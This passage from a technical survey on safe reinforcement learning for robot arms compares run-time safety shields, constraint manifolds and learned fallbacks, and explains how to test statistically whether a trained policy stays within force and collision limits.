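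A collision-free assembly task would resemble navigation more than locomotion because costs would be rare. In locomotion, a robot that runs too fast incurs a cost at every step until it slows down, which gives the critic plenty of examples. An arm may go thousands of steps without touching the fixture. According to the COX-Q paper, underestimating costs matters most and better exploration helps least when costs are rare. A graded clearance cost, which rises as the arm nears the fixture, would give the critic more examples.

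Contact also makes costs change abruptly. Against a fixture with a stiffness of 100 newtons per millimetre, pressing half a millimetre further adds 50 newtons. COX-Q's formula assumes that cost rises in proportion to the shift in the action, at a rate taken from the critic. Just above the surface, a critic trained on force may predict almost no rise, so the formula would allow the full shift. Smaller maximum shifts near the fixture would reduce the risk, but someone would have to set them using information about the workspace that the critic lacks.

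An arm has to touch the fixture to seat a part, so reward and cost would probably conflict much more often than they did in navigation. That could make COX-Q's rule for choosing a direction more useful, as it seems to have been in the driving tests. Large safety margins would also reduce task performance more. If an arm needs 30 newtons to seat a part under a limit of 50, a critic that adds 25 newtons for uncertainty will rule out the contact the task requires.

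## Shields that correct actions at run time

Penalties, multipliers and cautious critics change what a policy learns, but the arm still executes whatever action the policy outputs. A shield uses a model to predict the effect of each action before the arm executes it, and changes or replaces the action if the model predicts a violation. This can enforce a limit at every time step, regardless of how much return an unsafe action offers, but it depends on the model being accurate.

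### Projection, fallback and masking

Shields correct actions in three main ways. Projection executes the safe action closest to the one the policy proposed. Replacement discards an unsafe proposal and uses a fallback, such as a controller that stops the arm. Masking shrinks the whole range of possible actions until it fits inside the safe region, so it changes safe proposals too.

Suppose a policy can move the gripper up to 15 mm towards a fixture in one step, but only the first 6 mm are safe. Masking then multiplies every step in that direction by 6/15.

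| Proposed step | Projection | Replacement by a stop | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 5 mm | 5 mm | 2 mm |
| 10 mm | 6 mm | 0 mm | 4 mm |
| 15 mm | 6 mm | 0 mm | 6 mm |

Projection changes the action least, but it moves the arm to the edge of the safe region whenever the policy's action would take it past that edge. Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) object in *X-Safe* that a manipulation policy then has to work in near-collision positions much of the time. A stop is easy to verify, but the policy often outputs the same unsafe action at the next step, so the arm stays where it is. Masking avoids both problems but slows movement near obstacles.

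### The safety layer

Dalal and colleagues built a projection shield that needs only a few arithmetic operations per step. Their safety layer sits between DDPG's actor and the simulated system. It works with a safety signal *z*, a measured quantity that must stay at or below a limit *z*<sub>max</sub>, and predicts how the next action will change it:

$$z(s')\approx z(s)+g(s)^{\top}a .$$

A small neural network outputs *g(s)*, the sensitivity of the signal to each component of the action. Because the prediction is linear in the action, there is an exact formula for the closest action that meets the limit:

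$$a^*=a-\lambda\,g(s),\qquad \lambda=\max\left(0,\;\frac{z(s)+g(s)^{\top}a-z_{\max}}{g(s)^{\top}g(s)}\right).$$

The top of the fraction is the predicted excess over the limit. If there is no excess, λ is zero and the action passes unchanged. (The layer calculates this λ afresh at every step, unlike the multiplier in SAC-Lagrangian.)

Take an arm that is 5 cm from a fixture and must stay at least 2 cm away. The signal needs an upper limit, so let *z* be the negative of the clearance, which gives *z* = −5 and *z*<sub>max</sub> = −2. The policy proposes the action (0.8, 0.2). Each unit of the first component brings the arm 10 cm closer and the second has no effect, so *g* = (10, 0). The proposed action would end 3 cm inside the fixture, which is 5 cm too far. The correction is

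$$\lambda=\frac{-5+8+2}{100}=0.05,\qquad a^*=(0.8,\,0.2)-0.05\,(10,\,0)=(0.3,\,0.2).$$

The predicted clearance is now exactly 2 cm, and the second component of the movement is unchanged.

This formula assumes that at most one constraint needs correcting at a time. If several do, the layer corrects only for the one with the largest λ. If a second surface is 3 cm away and each unit of the second component brings the arm 10 cm closer to it, the corrected action (0.3, 0.2) leaves a gap of only 1 cm, and the layer still allows it. Dalal and colleagues had no trouble with corners in their tasks. For systems with several overlapping constraints, they suggest a general solver or a single signal for the smallest distance.

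The model was trained on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. A network with ten hidden units was enough, and a more accurate one did not always produce a better safety layer. Repeating one random action throughout each episode improved the predictions but made the safety layer worse, apparently because the data covered less varied behaviour.

With the layer, the agent violated no constraints on the four ball and spaceship tasks across all ten seeds. DDPG also learned faster and earned more reward. On the spaceship tasks, only the version with the layer converged, because touching a wall no longer cut short its search for the target. The violation count excludes the random episodes run before training, which ended whenever the agent violated a constraint. On a physical arm, somebody would have to collect the data from those episodes safely.

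The model also predicts only one step ahead. To allow for inertia, Dalal and colleagues started corrections 0.05 units from the wall in a corridor 1 unit wide. For a robot arm, this gap must be at least the stopping distance at the highest speed the arm might reach.

### An energy limit for handovers

A control barrier function (CBF) can deal with inertia by limiting how quickly the system approaches the edge of its safe set. The engineer chooses a function *h* of the state that is zero or positive where the system is safe and negative elsewhere. The filter then permits only commands that satisfy

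$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\kappa\,h ,$$

where κ is a positive constant. While *h* is large, it may fall quickly. At *h* = 0 it may not fall at all, so a system that starts in the safe set stays there, provided that the condition always holds.

The shield in *ContactRL* applies this to kinetic energy. Its barrier function is

$$h=0.30-\tfrac12\,(0.93)\,v^2 ,$$

with energy in joules, mass in kilograms and gripper speed *v* in metres per second. The safe set therefore ends at

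$$v=\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.30}{0.93}}\approx0.80\ \text{m/s}.$$

With κ = 10 per second, an arm moving at 0.5 m/s could accelerate at up to about 4 m/s², but an arm moving at 0.8 m/s could accelerate at only 0.03 m/s². In practice, a simpler shield smooths the policy's velocity command and, if the result is faster than 0.80 m/s, scales it down to that speed without changing its direction. In simulation, the shield removed late bursts of speed caused by random variation in the policy's actions.

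*ContactRL* claims more than a speed limit, however. It argues that bounding the energy also keeps the contact force below 50 newtons. Whether it does depends on how stiff the contact is. If a linear spring of stiffness *k* absorbs all the energy *E*, the peak force is

$$F=\sqrt{2Ek}.$$

At 0.30 J, the peak force stays below 50 newtons only if the stiffness *k* is less than about 4,200 N/m. The paper gives no stiffness for the hand. ISO/TS 15066 (2016), a technical specification for robots that work alongside people, lists 75,000 N/m for hands and fingers, which would make the peak about 212 newtons. A hand that is free to move absorbs less of the energy, but the peak would still be about 125 newtons for the 0.5 kg hand in the paper's simulation. Keeping the peak below 50 newtons at 75,000 N/m would require an energy cap of roughly 0.017 J, which corresponds to a speed of 0.19 m/s.

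Real tissue is not a linear spring, so these figures are only estimates, but they are too far above 50 newtons to support a guarantee. The mass is doubtful too, because 0.93 kg is about what the gripper weighs without the arm. The energy cap also does not limit slow pressing, because an arm under position control can rest against a trapped hand, with no kinetic energy, and keep pushing.

In *ContactRL*'s physical trials, a UR3e arm took five different objects from participants' palms in two poses, three times each, for 360 handovers in total. The normal force stayed below 10 newtons in every handover and below 7 newtons in 95% of them. Cylinders and screws led to higher forces than cubes. The paper reports twelve participants, but the degrees of freedom in its statistical tests correspond to eight, so the tests may omit some of the data.

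The energy cap probably did not produce these low forces. Even at 4,200 N/m, a peak of 10 newtons corresponds to an impact at about 0.16 m/s, a fifth of the permitted speed. The policy had already learned to approach gently in simulation, through the force and proximity terms in its reward. All the physical handovers used the shield, so there is no unshielded group to compare them with. The participants were also told to be cautious, and some moved their hands to help the gripper. In a separate test of 30 reaches, only half ended within 1 cm of the target. The force sensor sat behind the gripper, where it would register only part of a very brief knock.

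### Braking before a limit

A barrier on position has to account for speed, because an arm cannot stop at once. Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, therefore restrict acceleration. For an arm at distance *x* from a boundary and approaching it at speed *v*, the simplest version of their condition limits acceleration towards the boundary to

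$$a\le-\kappa v+\frac{\kappa^2}{4}\,x .$$

At κ = 10 per second and a speed of 0.5 m/s, the right-hand side reaches zero at a distance of 20 cm, and the arm has to slow down from there. If it follows the limit exactly, it never brakes harder than about 0.9 m/s² and never crosses the boundary. A larger κ would let the arm get closer before braking, but it would have to brake harder.

Their filter, Acc-CBF-QP, combines such conditions for joint positions, joint speeds and collisions between parts of the robot with torque limits. At every step, it solves a quadratic program, a small optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. One version finds the permitted acceleration whose torques are closest to the policy's. Another finds the permitted acceleration closest to the one the policy's torques would have produced.

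The guarantee holds if the program always has a solution and the robot accelerates as the model predicts. If the actual acceleration is off by at most δ, a joint that starts within its speed limit can exceed it by at most δ/κ. With δ = 0.5 rad/s² and κ = 10, the excess is at most 0.05 rad/s. Muraccioli and colleagues reduce δ with an observer, which estimates outside forces and modelling errors from the robot's motion.

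On a physical Kinova Gen3 arm, the filter hardly affected normal movement. When the arm moved back and forth between two targets 20 cm apart, its filtered path stayed as close to the unfiltered policy's average path as individual unfiltered runs did. The researchers then started the arm from a position outside the policy's training conditions. The unfiltered policy drove a joint past its limit and triggered an emergency shutdown, while the filtered policy stayed within all limits. These tests covered the robot's own limits, not collisions with a fixture.

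A physical Unitree H1 humanoid was harder to model, partly because the mass in its official description was off by more than 8 kg. The unfiltered walking policy violated limits 10.04 times per second. The filter cut this to 0.80 in the version that matches torque and 1.32 in the version that matches acceleration. Nearly all of the improvement came from torque limits, where violations fell from 8.97 per second to zero. Speed violations fell from 1.05 per second to 0.80 with the torque version but rose to 1.32 with the acceleration version. In simulation, where the model was nearly exact, there were no violations with either version.

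### Masking with sampled safe regions

X-Safe, the shield that Beaudin and colleagues propose, uses a simulator to check whether arm positions collide with anything, instead of relying on a hand-designed barrier function. At each step, it samples 1,024 joint configurations from a region around the current one and checks them all. Where it finds collisions, it cuts off part of the region with a flat boundary. It repeats this until a statistical test indicates that almost none of the remaining region is in collision, then masks the policy's action to fit within that region.

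The shield guarantees, with probability at least 99.5%, that no more than 2% of the region's volume is unsafe. For a sequence of *n* actions, the chance that at least one region exceeds this limit is at most 0.5% times *n*. Using this guarantee to bound the probability of a collision requires assuming that the action is equally likely to land anywhere in the region. A policy that reaches for an object beside an obstacle might instead favour the unsafe 2%. Beaudin and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable and add extra samples around the intended movement, but they want the assumption tested further. The shield also requires the position of every obstacle, and the obstacles must not move much between checks.

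In simulation, a Franka Panda arm picked a can out of a cluttered bin using a policy learned by imitation, not reinforcement learning. RAIL, an earlier shield, uses a simplified model of the arm to calculate where the arm could go.

| Shield | Successful episodes | Time steps in collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 31.3% |
| RAIL | 53.2% | 0.8% |
| X-Safe | 66.4% | 0.04% |

X-Safe intervened in 54% of steps, compared with 22.5% for RAIL, because masking shortens even safe movements near obstacles.

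Beaudin and colleagues tested a physical xArm7 with an obstacle in the usual path of its image-based policy. Without the shield, the arm hit something in all 25 runs and completed the task in 52% of them. With the shield, it had no collisions in 25 runs and completed the task in 44%, but successful runs took an average of 97 seconds instead of 54. The fallback and the policy sometimes pushed the arm in opposite directions, so it moved back and forth beside the obstacle without making progress.

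This kind of shield suits tasks in which the arm must avoid an object altogether. To seat a part, the arm must touch the fixture, so X-Safe's collision check would have to allow that contact, and a separate mechanism would have to limit the contact force.

### Constraint manifolds

ATACOM (acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold) gives the agent a new set of controls that can only produce safe movement, instead of checking its commands. Magliano and colleagues describe how it works and propose an improvement.

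ATACOM adds a slack variable μ to each constraint to measure how much room is left. The constraint *k(s)* ≤ 0 becomes *k(s)* + μ = 0, with μ ≥ 0. The pairs of state and slack that satisfy this equation form a surface called the constraint manifold. The agent chooses a movement along this surface, and ATACOM converts it into a robot command. Near a boundary, the slack can change only slowly, which limits how fast the arm can approach it.

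With one obstacle and one direction of movement, ATACOM multiplies the agent's chosen speed by

$$\frac{A}{\sqrt{1+A^2}},\qquad A=e^{\beta\mu}-1 ,$$

if the movement along the surface has unit length. At β = 10 per metre, a speed of 0.5 m/s becomes 0.27 m/s with 5 cm of room and 0.05 m/s with 1 cm. At the boundary it is zero. A smaller β makes the slow zone wider.

The same factor slows the arm as it moves away, so an agent that drifts close to a boundary has trouble leaving. Magliano and colleagues' version with directional constraints calculates whether the chosen action would bring the arm closer to each boundary, and ignores the constraints for boundaries the arm is moving away from. In the example, an arm with 1 cm of room still approaches at 0.05 m/s but can retreat at the full 0.5 m/s.

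Both versions need a mathematical model of the robot and of the constraints, and the motors must be able to counteract any drift towards a boundary. This usually means the arm can't be at more boundaries at once than it has independent controls. With a perfect model, the directional version keeps the safety guarantee of the original.

Magliano and colleagues trained SAC with each version, using 15 seeds per task. On simulated air hockey and quadrotor tasks, the directional version learned faster and usually performed better. On the KUKA iiwa arm, where plain SAC could not learn the task, the directional version scored more often and hit the puck harder. Violations were close to zero with both versions, though the directional one had more early in training because it allowed more movement. The faster KUKA policies may also have violated constraints slightly, since the model left out motor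 torques and the low-level controller.

A later variant, D-ATACOM, learns its constraints from data. Directional constraints helped it on the velocity-controlled hockey arm but had no clear effect on the acceleration-controlled one.

### Learned fallbacks

When there is no good model of the robot or its surroundings, both the check and the fallback can be learned. Recovery RL (2021), an early example, trained a critic to estimate the discounted probability of a future violation and handed control to a separate recovery policy whenever the estimate was too high.

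*Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) replaces that critic with a world model, a network that predicts what will happen over the next few steps. If the predicted risk exceeds a threshold, a recovery policy chooses the action. The world model and recovery policy are fixed before the robot starts to practise, while PPO continues to improve the task policy.

They tested the method on four simulated tasks in which a Sawyer arm pushes a puck or ball without knocking it out of reach or hitting a fragile object. Over a million training steps, it reduced failed episodes by an average of 43.6% compared with the same learner without protection. The protected learner still failed often, from about 880 episodes in the soccer task to 3,390 in pushing a fragile object around a wall. Replacing the world model with Recovery RL's critic increased failures in all four tasks and nearly doubled them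 in soccer.

On a physical Franka arm, the method reduced failures by 73.1% over 50 training episodes per task. Li and colleagues first had to collect examples of failures by steering the arm into them remotely. All the demonstrations for one task took 30 to 60 minutes. Causing failures deliberately is practical when a ball rolls off the table, but less practical when a fixture gets bent.

RBGA, from Yu and colleagues, chooses between two policies for a dexterous hand according to the cost allowance left in the episode. A guide policy, trained earlier on stored data, and a new policy, still in training, each propose an action. A cost critic estimates the future cost of taking each action and then following the new policy. RBGA executes the guide's action if its estimated cost fits the remaining allowance and exceeds that of the new policy's action by no more than a set margin. Otherwise,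 it executes the new policy's action if that fits.

Suppose the cost limit is 10, the episode has accumulated a cost of 7, and the margin is 1, with no discounting. If the cost estimates are 2.5 for the guide's action and 2 for the new policy's action, the guide acts. If the guide's estimate is 3.5 instead, the new policy acts. If the accumulated cost is already 9, neither action fits within the limit, so RBGA picks the one with the lower estimate.

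Whenever the chosen action fits the allowance, the cost so far plus the expected future cost exceeds the limit by at most the critic's largest error. This bounds an expectation, so the cost in a single episode can still be higher. The bound also relies on the critic's cost estimates, and such estimates are often too low in off-policy training. The guide in RBGA acts for a shrinking part of each episode and eventually not at all, so RBGA is a training aid rather than a permanent shield.

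### Model errors and impossible corrections

The safety layer's prediction can be wrong in the same way as a learned fallback's. In the worked example, if each unit of the first component moves the arm 14 cm instead of 10 cm, the corrected action leaves a clearance of 0.8 cm instead of 2 cm. The usual remedy is a wider margin. In another 20 runs on the xArm7, Beaudin and colleagues estimated the obstacle's position with a camera and enlarged the obstacle by 2 mm, the size of the calibration error. The arm still had no collisions. Such a margin protects only against measured errors, and it takes away space the task may need.

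Sometimes no available action is safe. If the arm in the example were already 15 cm past its required clearance, the formula would give −1.5 for the first component, but most controllers accept only values between −1 and 1. Acc-CBF-QP has the same problem when its constraints conflict. On uneven ground in simulation, the humanoid's quadratic program had no solution in about 5% of cases in the torque-matching version and 11% in the other.

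Muraccioli and colleagues tried two fallbacks for when no solution exists. One damps the joints until a solution exists again, and the other applies the policy's own torques, clipped to the motor limits. The two did not differ significantly in how long the robot stayed up, and both give up the formal guarantee. The paper suggests relaxing the less important limits first, for example allowing a joint to move too fast before allowing a collision.

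When its statistical test fails, X-Safe falls back on moving the arm towards the centre of the region it has found, away from the nearest boundaries. The simulated Franka used this fallback in about 4% of steps. When Beaudin and colleagues replaced it with a stop, the success rate fell from 66% to 44% because the arm got stuck beside obstacles. The fallback is safe only if the centre of the region is actually free.

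### Which action enters the replay buffer

If a shield is active during training, each corrected step involves two actions, the one the actor proposed and the one the arm executed. The designer of an off-policy agent has to choose which to store.

Storing the executed action trains the critic on movements the arm actually made. In the safety-layer example, the buffer contains the executed action (0.3, 0.2) but not the proposed action (0.8, 0.2), so the critic has to extrapolate the proposed action's value. If that estimate is too high, the actor keeps proposing the action, but the arm never executes it, so no new data corrects the error. The error can get worse if the algorithm does not also pass the next action *a'* through the shield, because the critic's target then includes the value of an action that the arm will not take.

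Storing the proposed action makes the shield part of the environment. The critic then learns what happens when the actor proposes (0.8, 0.2) and the shield corrects it, and the critic's target needs no change. But these transitions are correct only for one shield. If the engineer increases the required clearance from 2 cm to 3 cm, the same proposal leads to a different movement and the old data is misleading. Storing both the proposed and executed actions, along with the cost, makes it possible to train on either action later.

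RBGA stores the action the hand executed, whichever policy proposed it. Li and colleagues also train on executed recovery actions, but with PPO, whose update assumes that the policy being trained chose them, even though the task policy may have given a recovery action almost no chance. They argue that training on these actions still improves learning, assuming that safe actions have a higher average advantage than risky ones. That assumption is plausible when a failure ruins the task, but it is false in the two-route example because the colliding route earns more.

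### Gradients that disappear

The choice of shield also affects what the actor can learn. The safety layer turns (0.8, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.2) into the same action, (0.3, 0.2). If the actor learns through the layer, a small change in the first component has no effect on the outcome, so its gradient is zero. In general, the layer multiplies the gradient by

$$I-\frac{g\,g^{\top}}{g^{\top}g},$$

which removes exactly the direction in which the proposal was unsafe. The actor can still learn to move sideways, but it gets no signal to stop pushing towards the fixture.

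Scaling the whole action without changing its direction keeps more of the gradient signal. *ActSafeGuard* (Ma, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shortens an unsafe movement until it ends at the boundary. In the example, (0.8, 0.2) becomes (0.3, 0.075). A longer proposal in the same direction gives the same result, so the gradient with respect to length is zero. Changing the direction still moves the end point along the boundary, which lets the actor learn to steer round an obstacle.

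X-Safe's masking preserves the gradient for length as well. Proposals of 5, 10 and 15 mm become 2, 4 and 6 mm, so they remain distinct, and the gradient is 40% of its original size. The gradient becomes very small when almost no safe space is left.

### Dependence on the shield

An agent that trains behind a shield doesn't experience the collisions its proposed actions would have caused. It may therefore keep proposing those actions, and if the shield later fails or somebody switches it off, the arm will collide. In Dalal and colleagues' recordings of the spaceship in a corridor, corrections became less frequent during training, so the agent learned at least some of the safe behaviour itself. An engineer can encourage this by subtracting from the reward a small penalty proportional to the size of each correction. The problem takes a different form with ATACOM, because the policy's outputs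 make sense only as movements along the constraint manifold.

Adding a shield after training avoids this dependence but can make the policy much less effective. In the two-route example, an arm trained only on reward heads for the fast route. If a shield stops it at the fixture on every attempt, it may earn nothing, while an agent trained with the shield could have learned the slow route and earned 6. Beaudin and colleagues expect some loss whenever a shield changes the conditions a policy was trained for, and recommend fine-tuning with the shield in place. Muraccioli and colleagues warn that a filter may restrict exploration too much if it is present from the start, and may have little effect if it is added after the policy has learned to avoid most violations.

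Ma and colleagues tested how much training with a safeguard helps two large pretrained manipulation models, π0.5 and Fast-WAM. They compared it with projection and truncation, which correct actions only after training. The table gives the average success rate over four tasks.

| Model and limits | No safeguard | Projection | Truncation | Trained with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, position | 75.25% | 74.75% | 77.25% | 80.25% |
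| π0.5, position and speed | 75.25% | 76.25% | 76.75% | 81.50% |
| Fast-WAM, position | 83.25% | 76.25% | 79.50% | 82.00% |
| Fast-WAM, position and speed | 83.25% | 75.50% | 81.75% | 83.00% |

Training with the safeguard gave a higher success rate than either later correction in all four rows, by 1.25 to 7.5 percentage points. With Fast-WAM, it recovered most of the drop in success rate caused by the other corrections. Both models learned from demonstrations, so their training data already showed successful movements. A reinforcement learning agent has to find such movements itself, and a shield that blocks too much could prevent it from ever finding them.

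## Testing whether a policy keeps the limit

A finished policy needs testing to check whether it stays within its cost limit, whichever method trained it. The test requires freezing the policy and running it in new episodes that were not used to train or select it.

### Decisions to make before the test

The engineer should first write down what counts as a violation and whether the limit applies to an average, each episode or every step. *ROBOGATE* (2026), a system for validating robot policies, has five fixed thresholds, including a grasp success rate of at least 92%, a drop rate of at most 3% and no collisions. A policy must meet all five, so a high success rate cannot make up for a collision. A threshold of zero collisions means little unless the rule also sets the number of episodes.

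The rule for choosing a checkpoint also has to be set before anyone sees the results. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true violation rate of 5%, and each is tested on 50 episodes. Each checkpoint has a 7.7% chance of finishing with no violations, but there is about an 80% chance that at least one of the 20 will. If that checkpoint is chosen because of its clean record, the record is mostly due to luck. Choosing the checkpoint on one set of episodes and testing it on another avoids this problem.

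A SAC policy needs separate tests with sampled actions and with its mean action, because its collision rate can differ between them. Only the result for the version that will run on the deployed arm counts towards acceptance.

No single figure is enough to describe the result.

| Figure to report | What it can hide on its own |
|---|---|
| Success rate | Collisions on the way to the goal |
| Mean cost per episode | A few very bad episodes, or many with one small violation each |
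| Share of episodes with any violation | How long or hard the contact was |
| Highest cost and peak force | How often milder violations happen |
| Violations during training | How the final policy behaves |
| Shield interventions | Whether the corrected actions would have done any harm |

### Low average cost, many collisions

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, the mobile-robot study that gave every method a TD3 backbone, shows how much these figures can conflict. In its simulation, a small wheeled robot drives to a goal in a 10-metre square arena with eight cylindrical obstacles. Each step within 0.5 m of an obstacle has a cost of 1. Coming within 0.4 m counts as a collision and ends the episode. The paper's own method, VIA, limits the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes.

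| Method | Reached goal | Collided | Average cost | States judged safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, reward only | 76.7% | 15.0% | not reported | 98.4% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 64.0% | 36.0% | 3.52 | 94.3% |
| CVaR-CPO | 76.0% | 24.0% | 3.22 | 94.1% |
| WCSAC | 88.0% | 12.0% | 1.79 | 95.6% |
| RCPO | 90.0% | 4.0% | 1.17 | 97.4% |
| VIA | 98.3% | 1.7% | 1.52 | 99.1% |

RCPO has the lowest average cost, but VIA reaches the goal more often and collides less. This can happen because a collision stops the cost count. A robot that drives straight at an obstacle at 5 cm per step crosses the danger zone in about two steps and collides with a cost of only 2 or 3. A robot that passes the same obstacle at a distance of 0.45 m for eight steps arrives safely with a cost of 8. SAC-Lagrangian's average cost of 3.52 is therefore misleading. It is well below the limit of 10 that the study used for VIA, but SAC-Lagrangian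 collided in more than a third of its episodes.

Average cost also doesn't show whether a robot runs out of time before reaching the goal, because a robot that stays in open space until the time limit has no cost. RCPO reached the goal in 90% of episodes and collided in 4%, so it ran out of time in the other 6%.

The last column comes from a different test, which checks how the policy handles small errors in its inputs. For each state along the recorded paths, the researchers calculated bounds on the actions the policy might output if every input could be slightly wrong. They simulated nine actions from within those bounds for one control step and judged the state safe if none led to a collision. This can reveal a policy that avoids obstacles only when its sensors are exact. But the score is based on states instead of episodes, and most states on the way to a collision are safe. Plain TD3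 collided in 15% of episodes and still had the second-highest score. Even in the episodes that ended in a collision, 85.2% of its states passed.

The order of the top two methods is uncertain on any of these measures. Five seeds and ten fixed start-goal pairs per method would make 50 episodes, although VIA's 1.7% collision rate fits one collision in 60 better than any count out of 50. RCPO's 4% would be two collisions in 50. The two methods' average costs are also close compared with the spread across seeds, about 1.5 for both. SAC-Lagrangian's 36%, or about 18 collisions in 50, is much harder to explain by chance.

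### Counting cost-free episodes

If any contact is unacceptable, the obvious measure is the share of episodes without contact. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) call this the safety probability in their paper on SB-TRPO, an on-policy method for problems with a cost limit of zero. Each update must achieve a set fraction of the largest available cost reduction (75% in the main tests) and can improve return within that constraint.

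When a simulated swimming robot had to stay below a speed limit, SB-TRPO had an average cost of 0.87 per episode, and CUP, an older constrained method, had 0.14. But 98% of SB-TRPO's episodes had no cost, compared with 90% of CUP's. SB-TRPO rarely broke the limit, but when it did, it stayed over for a long time, with an average cost of about 43 per bad episode. CUP broke the limit in five times as many episodes, with an average cost of about 1.4 in each. SB-TRPO is better if the first violation does all the damage, as when an arm cracks a glass plate, and CUP is better if the harm grows with each step over the limit.

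The safety probability also reveals failures that an average can hide. When a point robot drove to goals among the largest number of hazards, SB-TRPO had an average cost of 18, below the limit of 25 that is common on such tasks, but 32% of its episodes contained a violation. CPO had violations in 14% of episodes, but its average return was negative, so it was hardly doing the task.

To measure return and safety together, Wagner and colleagues also report a safe reward, which is the average return after setting the return of every episode with a violation to zero. This resembles the safe success rate that Hao used for the Panda arm. The safe reward penalizes violations only if returns are positive. CPO's average return on the goal task was −1.5, and setting the episodes with violations to zero raised its score to −1.3.

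Allowing a positive average cost during training could greatly reduce the share of cost-free episodes. In the swimming task, RCPO's share was 67% with a limit of zero and 0% with a limit of 15. In the point robot's goal task, it fell only from 85% to 71%. None of the robots was an arm, and the figures come from the last 50 training episodes for each of five seeds, when the policies were still exploring.

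*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) combines task and safety in a single yes-or-no result. An episode fails if the robot does not complete the task or if its total cost exceeds a budget. One PPO-Lagrangian agent, which drove a point robot to goals, failed the task in 5.8% of episodes, went over budget in 2.0%, and did at least one of the two in 7.75%. With a 5% threshold, this agent would pass a test of cost alone but fail the combined test. A yes-or-no result also simplifies the statistics.

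### How many episodes are enough

Suppose an arm breaks its limit in a share *p* of all episodes, and the test episodes are independent. The chance of seeing no violations in *n* episodes is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, points out that 20 episodes without a violation only show that the violation rate is probably below 13.9%. The bound falls to 0.8% with 360 such episodes and to 0.3% with 1,000.

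By the same formula, if the highest force in 1,000 episodes was 42 newtons, then with 95% confidence at most 0.3% of future episodes under the same conditions will exceed 42 newtons. The formula does not limit how far above 42 newtons the force in those episodes will go.

When violations do occur, the 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the violation rate is the rate at which that many or fewer would occur only 5% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1%, the test needs the following numbers of episodes.

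| Violations observed | Episodes needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

The engineer has to choose the number of episodes in advance. GS and colleagues suggest adding episodes only while certification is still possible given the early results, but *Physical AI* warns that fixed-sample bounds do not support optional stopping. Suppose an engineer using the table plans 299 episodes, sees one violation and extends the test to 473. The chance that an arm with a true violation rate of exactly 1% passes then rises from 5% to 7.6%, and further extensions would raise it again. Sequential tests allow early stopping because their thresholds account for repeated checks.

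Bounds on average cost are much looser. In one of the CORE-RL tests, the measured average over 10,000 episodes was 29.3, but the upper bound on the true average was 44.3. The bound was this loose because it had to hold for any distribution of costs, with costs of up to 1,000 possible in any episode.

Measuring a success rate also takes many episodes. According to *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark for manipulation, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points after 10 episodes and 10 points after 100. Comparing two policies takes fewer trials if the trials are paired, so that both policies start from the same positions with the same objects. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, gives 57 as the number of pairs needed to detect a 20-point difference.

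### The same hand thirty times

The formula for *n* episodes assumes that each one is drawn independently from the conditions the arm will meet. The 360 handovers in *ContactRL* had no violations, but they involved only 12 people, with 30 handovers each. A person who holds their palm steady once probably does so all 30 times, so the bound of 0.8% applies only to further handovers with these 12 people. For people in general, the sample size is 12, and the formula gives a bound of 22%. Even if the 12 were a random sample, for up to 22% of people the arm could break its limit at least once in 30 handovers with each person.

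For claims about unseen objects, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* recommends counting objects rather than trials. Testing five objects 200 times each provides evidence about those five but almost none about a sixth. Jobs in a continuous run depend on one another. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of industrial robot tasks, each job starts from the state the previous one left behind, so a dropped part can spoil the next ten jobs. *HolidayFactory 1.0* advises treating the whole run as one observation or modelling the dependence.

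The number of training seeds also matters, because a thousand test episodes of one policy provide very little evidence about the method that trained it. If five seeds all produce policies that keep the limit, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of future training runs that fail is still 45%.

### From simulation to hardware

Running many episodes is easy in simulation, so the bound can be very tight, but it covers only the simulated conditions. When the navigation researchers moved VIA to a physical Clearpath Jackal, a larger wheeled robot, its collision rate rose from 1.7% to 8.0% over 500 trials. The share of states judged safe barely changed, from 99.1% to 99.2%, so that measure did not reflect the increase in collisions. The laboratory had the same layout as the simulation, so the trials did not test a changed layout.

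Sensing errors can make a policy fail much more often. GS and colleagues trained a point robot to reach goals with TRPO-Lagrangian, an on-policy method with an adjustable multiplier, and tested it with a cost budget of 100 per episode. Random errors scaled to 5% of each sensor reading's range raised the combined failure rate from 2.9% to 25.2%. The share of episodes over budget rose from 2.1% to 8.2%, while the average cost fell from 29.3 to 26.1. Presumably the robot often lost its way in open space and occasionally got stuck in a hazard. Errors of up to 10% in the executed actions made almost no difference. Each agent came from a single training seed, so another policy might be sensitive to different things.

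Delay had less predictable effects. A reward-only PPO agent driving a simulated car went over budget in 19.5% of episodes without delay and 12.4% with a delay of five time steps. On an arm, a delay reduces the distance left for stopping. The policy that started braking 3 cm from the fixture at 0.25 m/s needed 1.6 cm to stop the arm. With a 60-millisecond delay, the arm travels another 1.5 cm before it starts to brake, and it touches the fixture at about 0.05 m/s.

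The effect of that contact depends on stiffness, which the mobile-robot tests did not vary. In the linear-spring estimate used earlier for *ContactRL*'s energy limit, the peak force grows with the square root of the stiffness. If the simulated fixture has a stiffness of 10 newtons per millimetre and the steel one has 160, an effective mass of 2 kg moving at 0.05 m/s produces a peak of 7 newtons in the simulation and 28 on the steel fixture. The difference is larger in slow pressing, where a position error of half a millimetre produces 5 newtons in the simulation and 80 on the steel fixture, well over a limit of 50. Engineers should therefore measure the stiffness of the real fixture, including the give in the arm and gripper, and repeat the simulated test at the highest value they find.

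Tests should also vary the layout. Hao's Panda arm, trained with a flat penalty, rarely reached its goal safely once the pillars were thicker. Moving the fixtures a few millimetres out of place would show whether an assembly policy has the same weakness.

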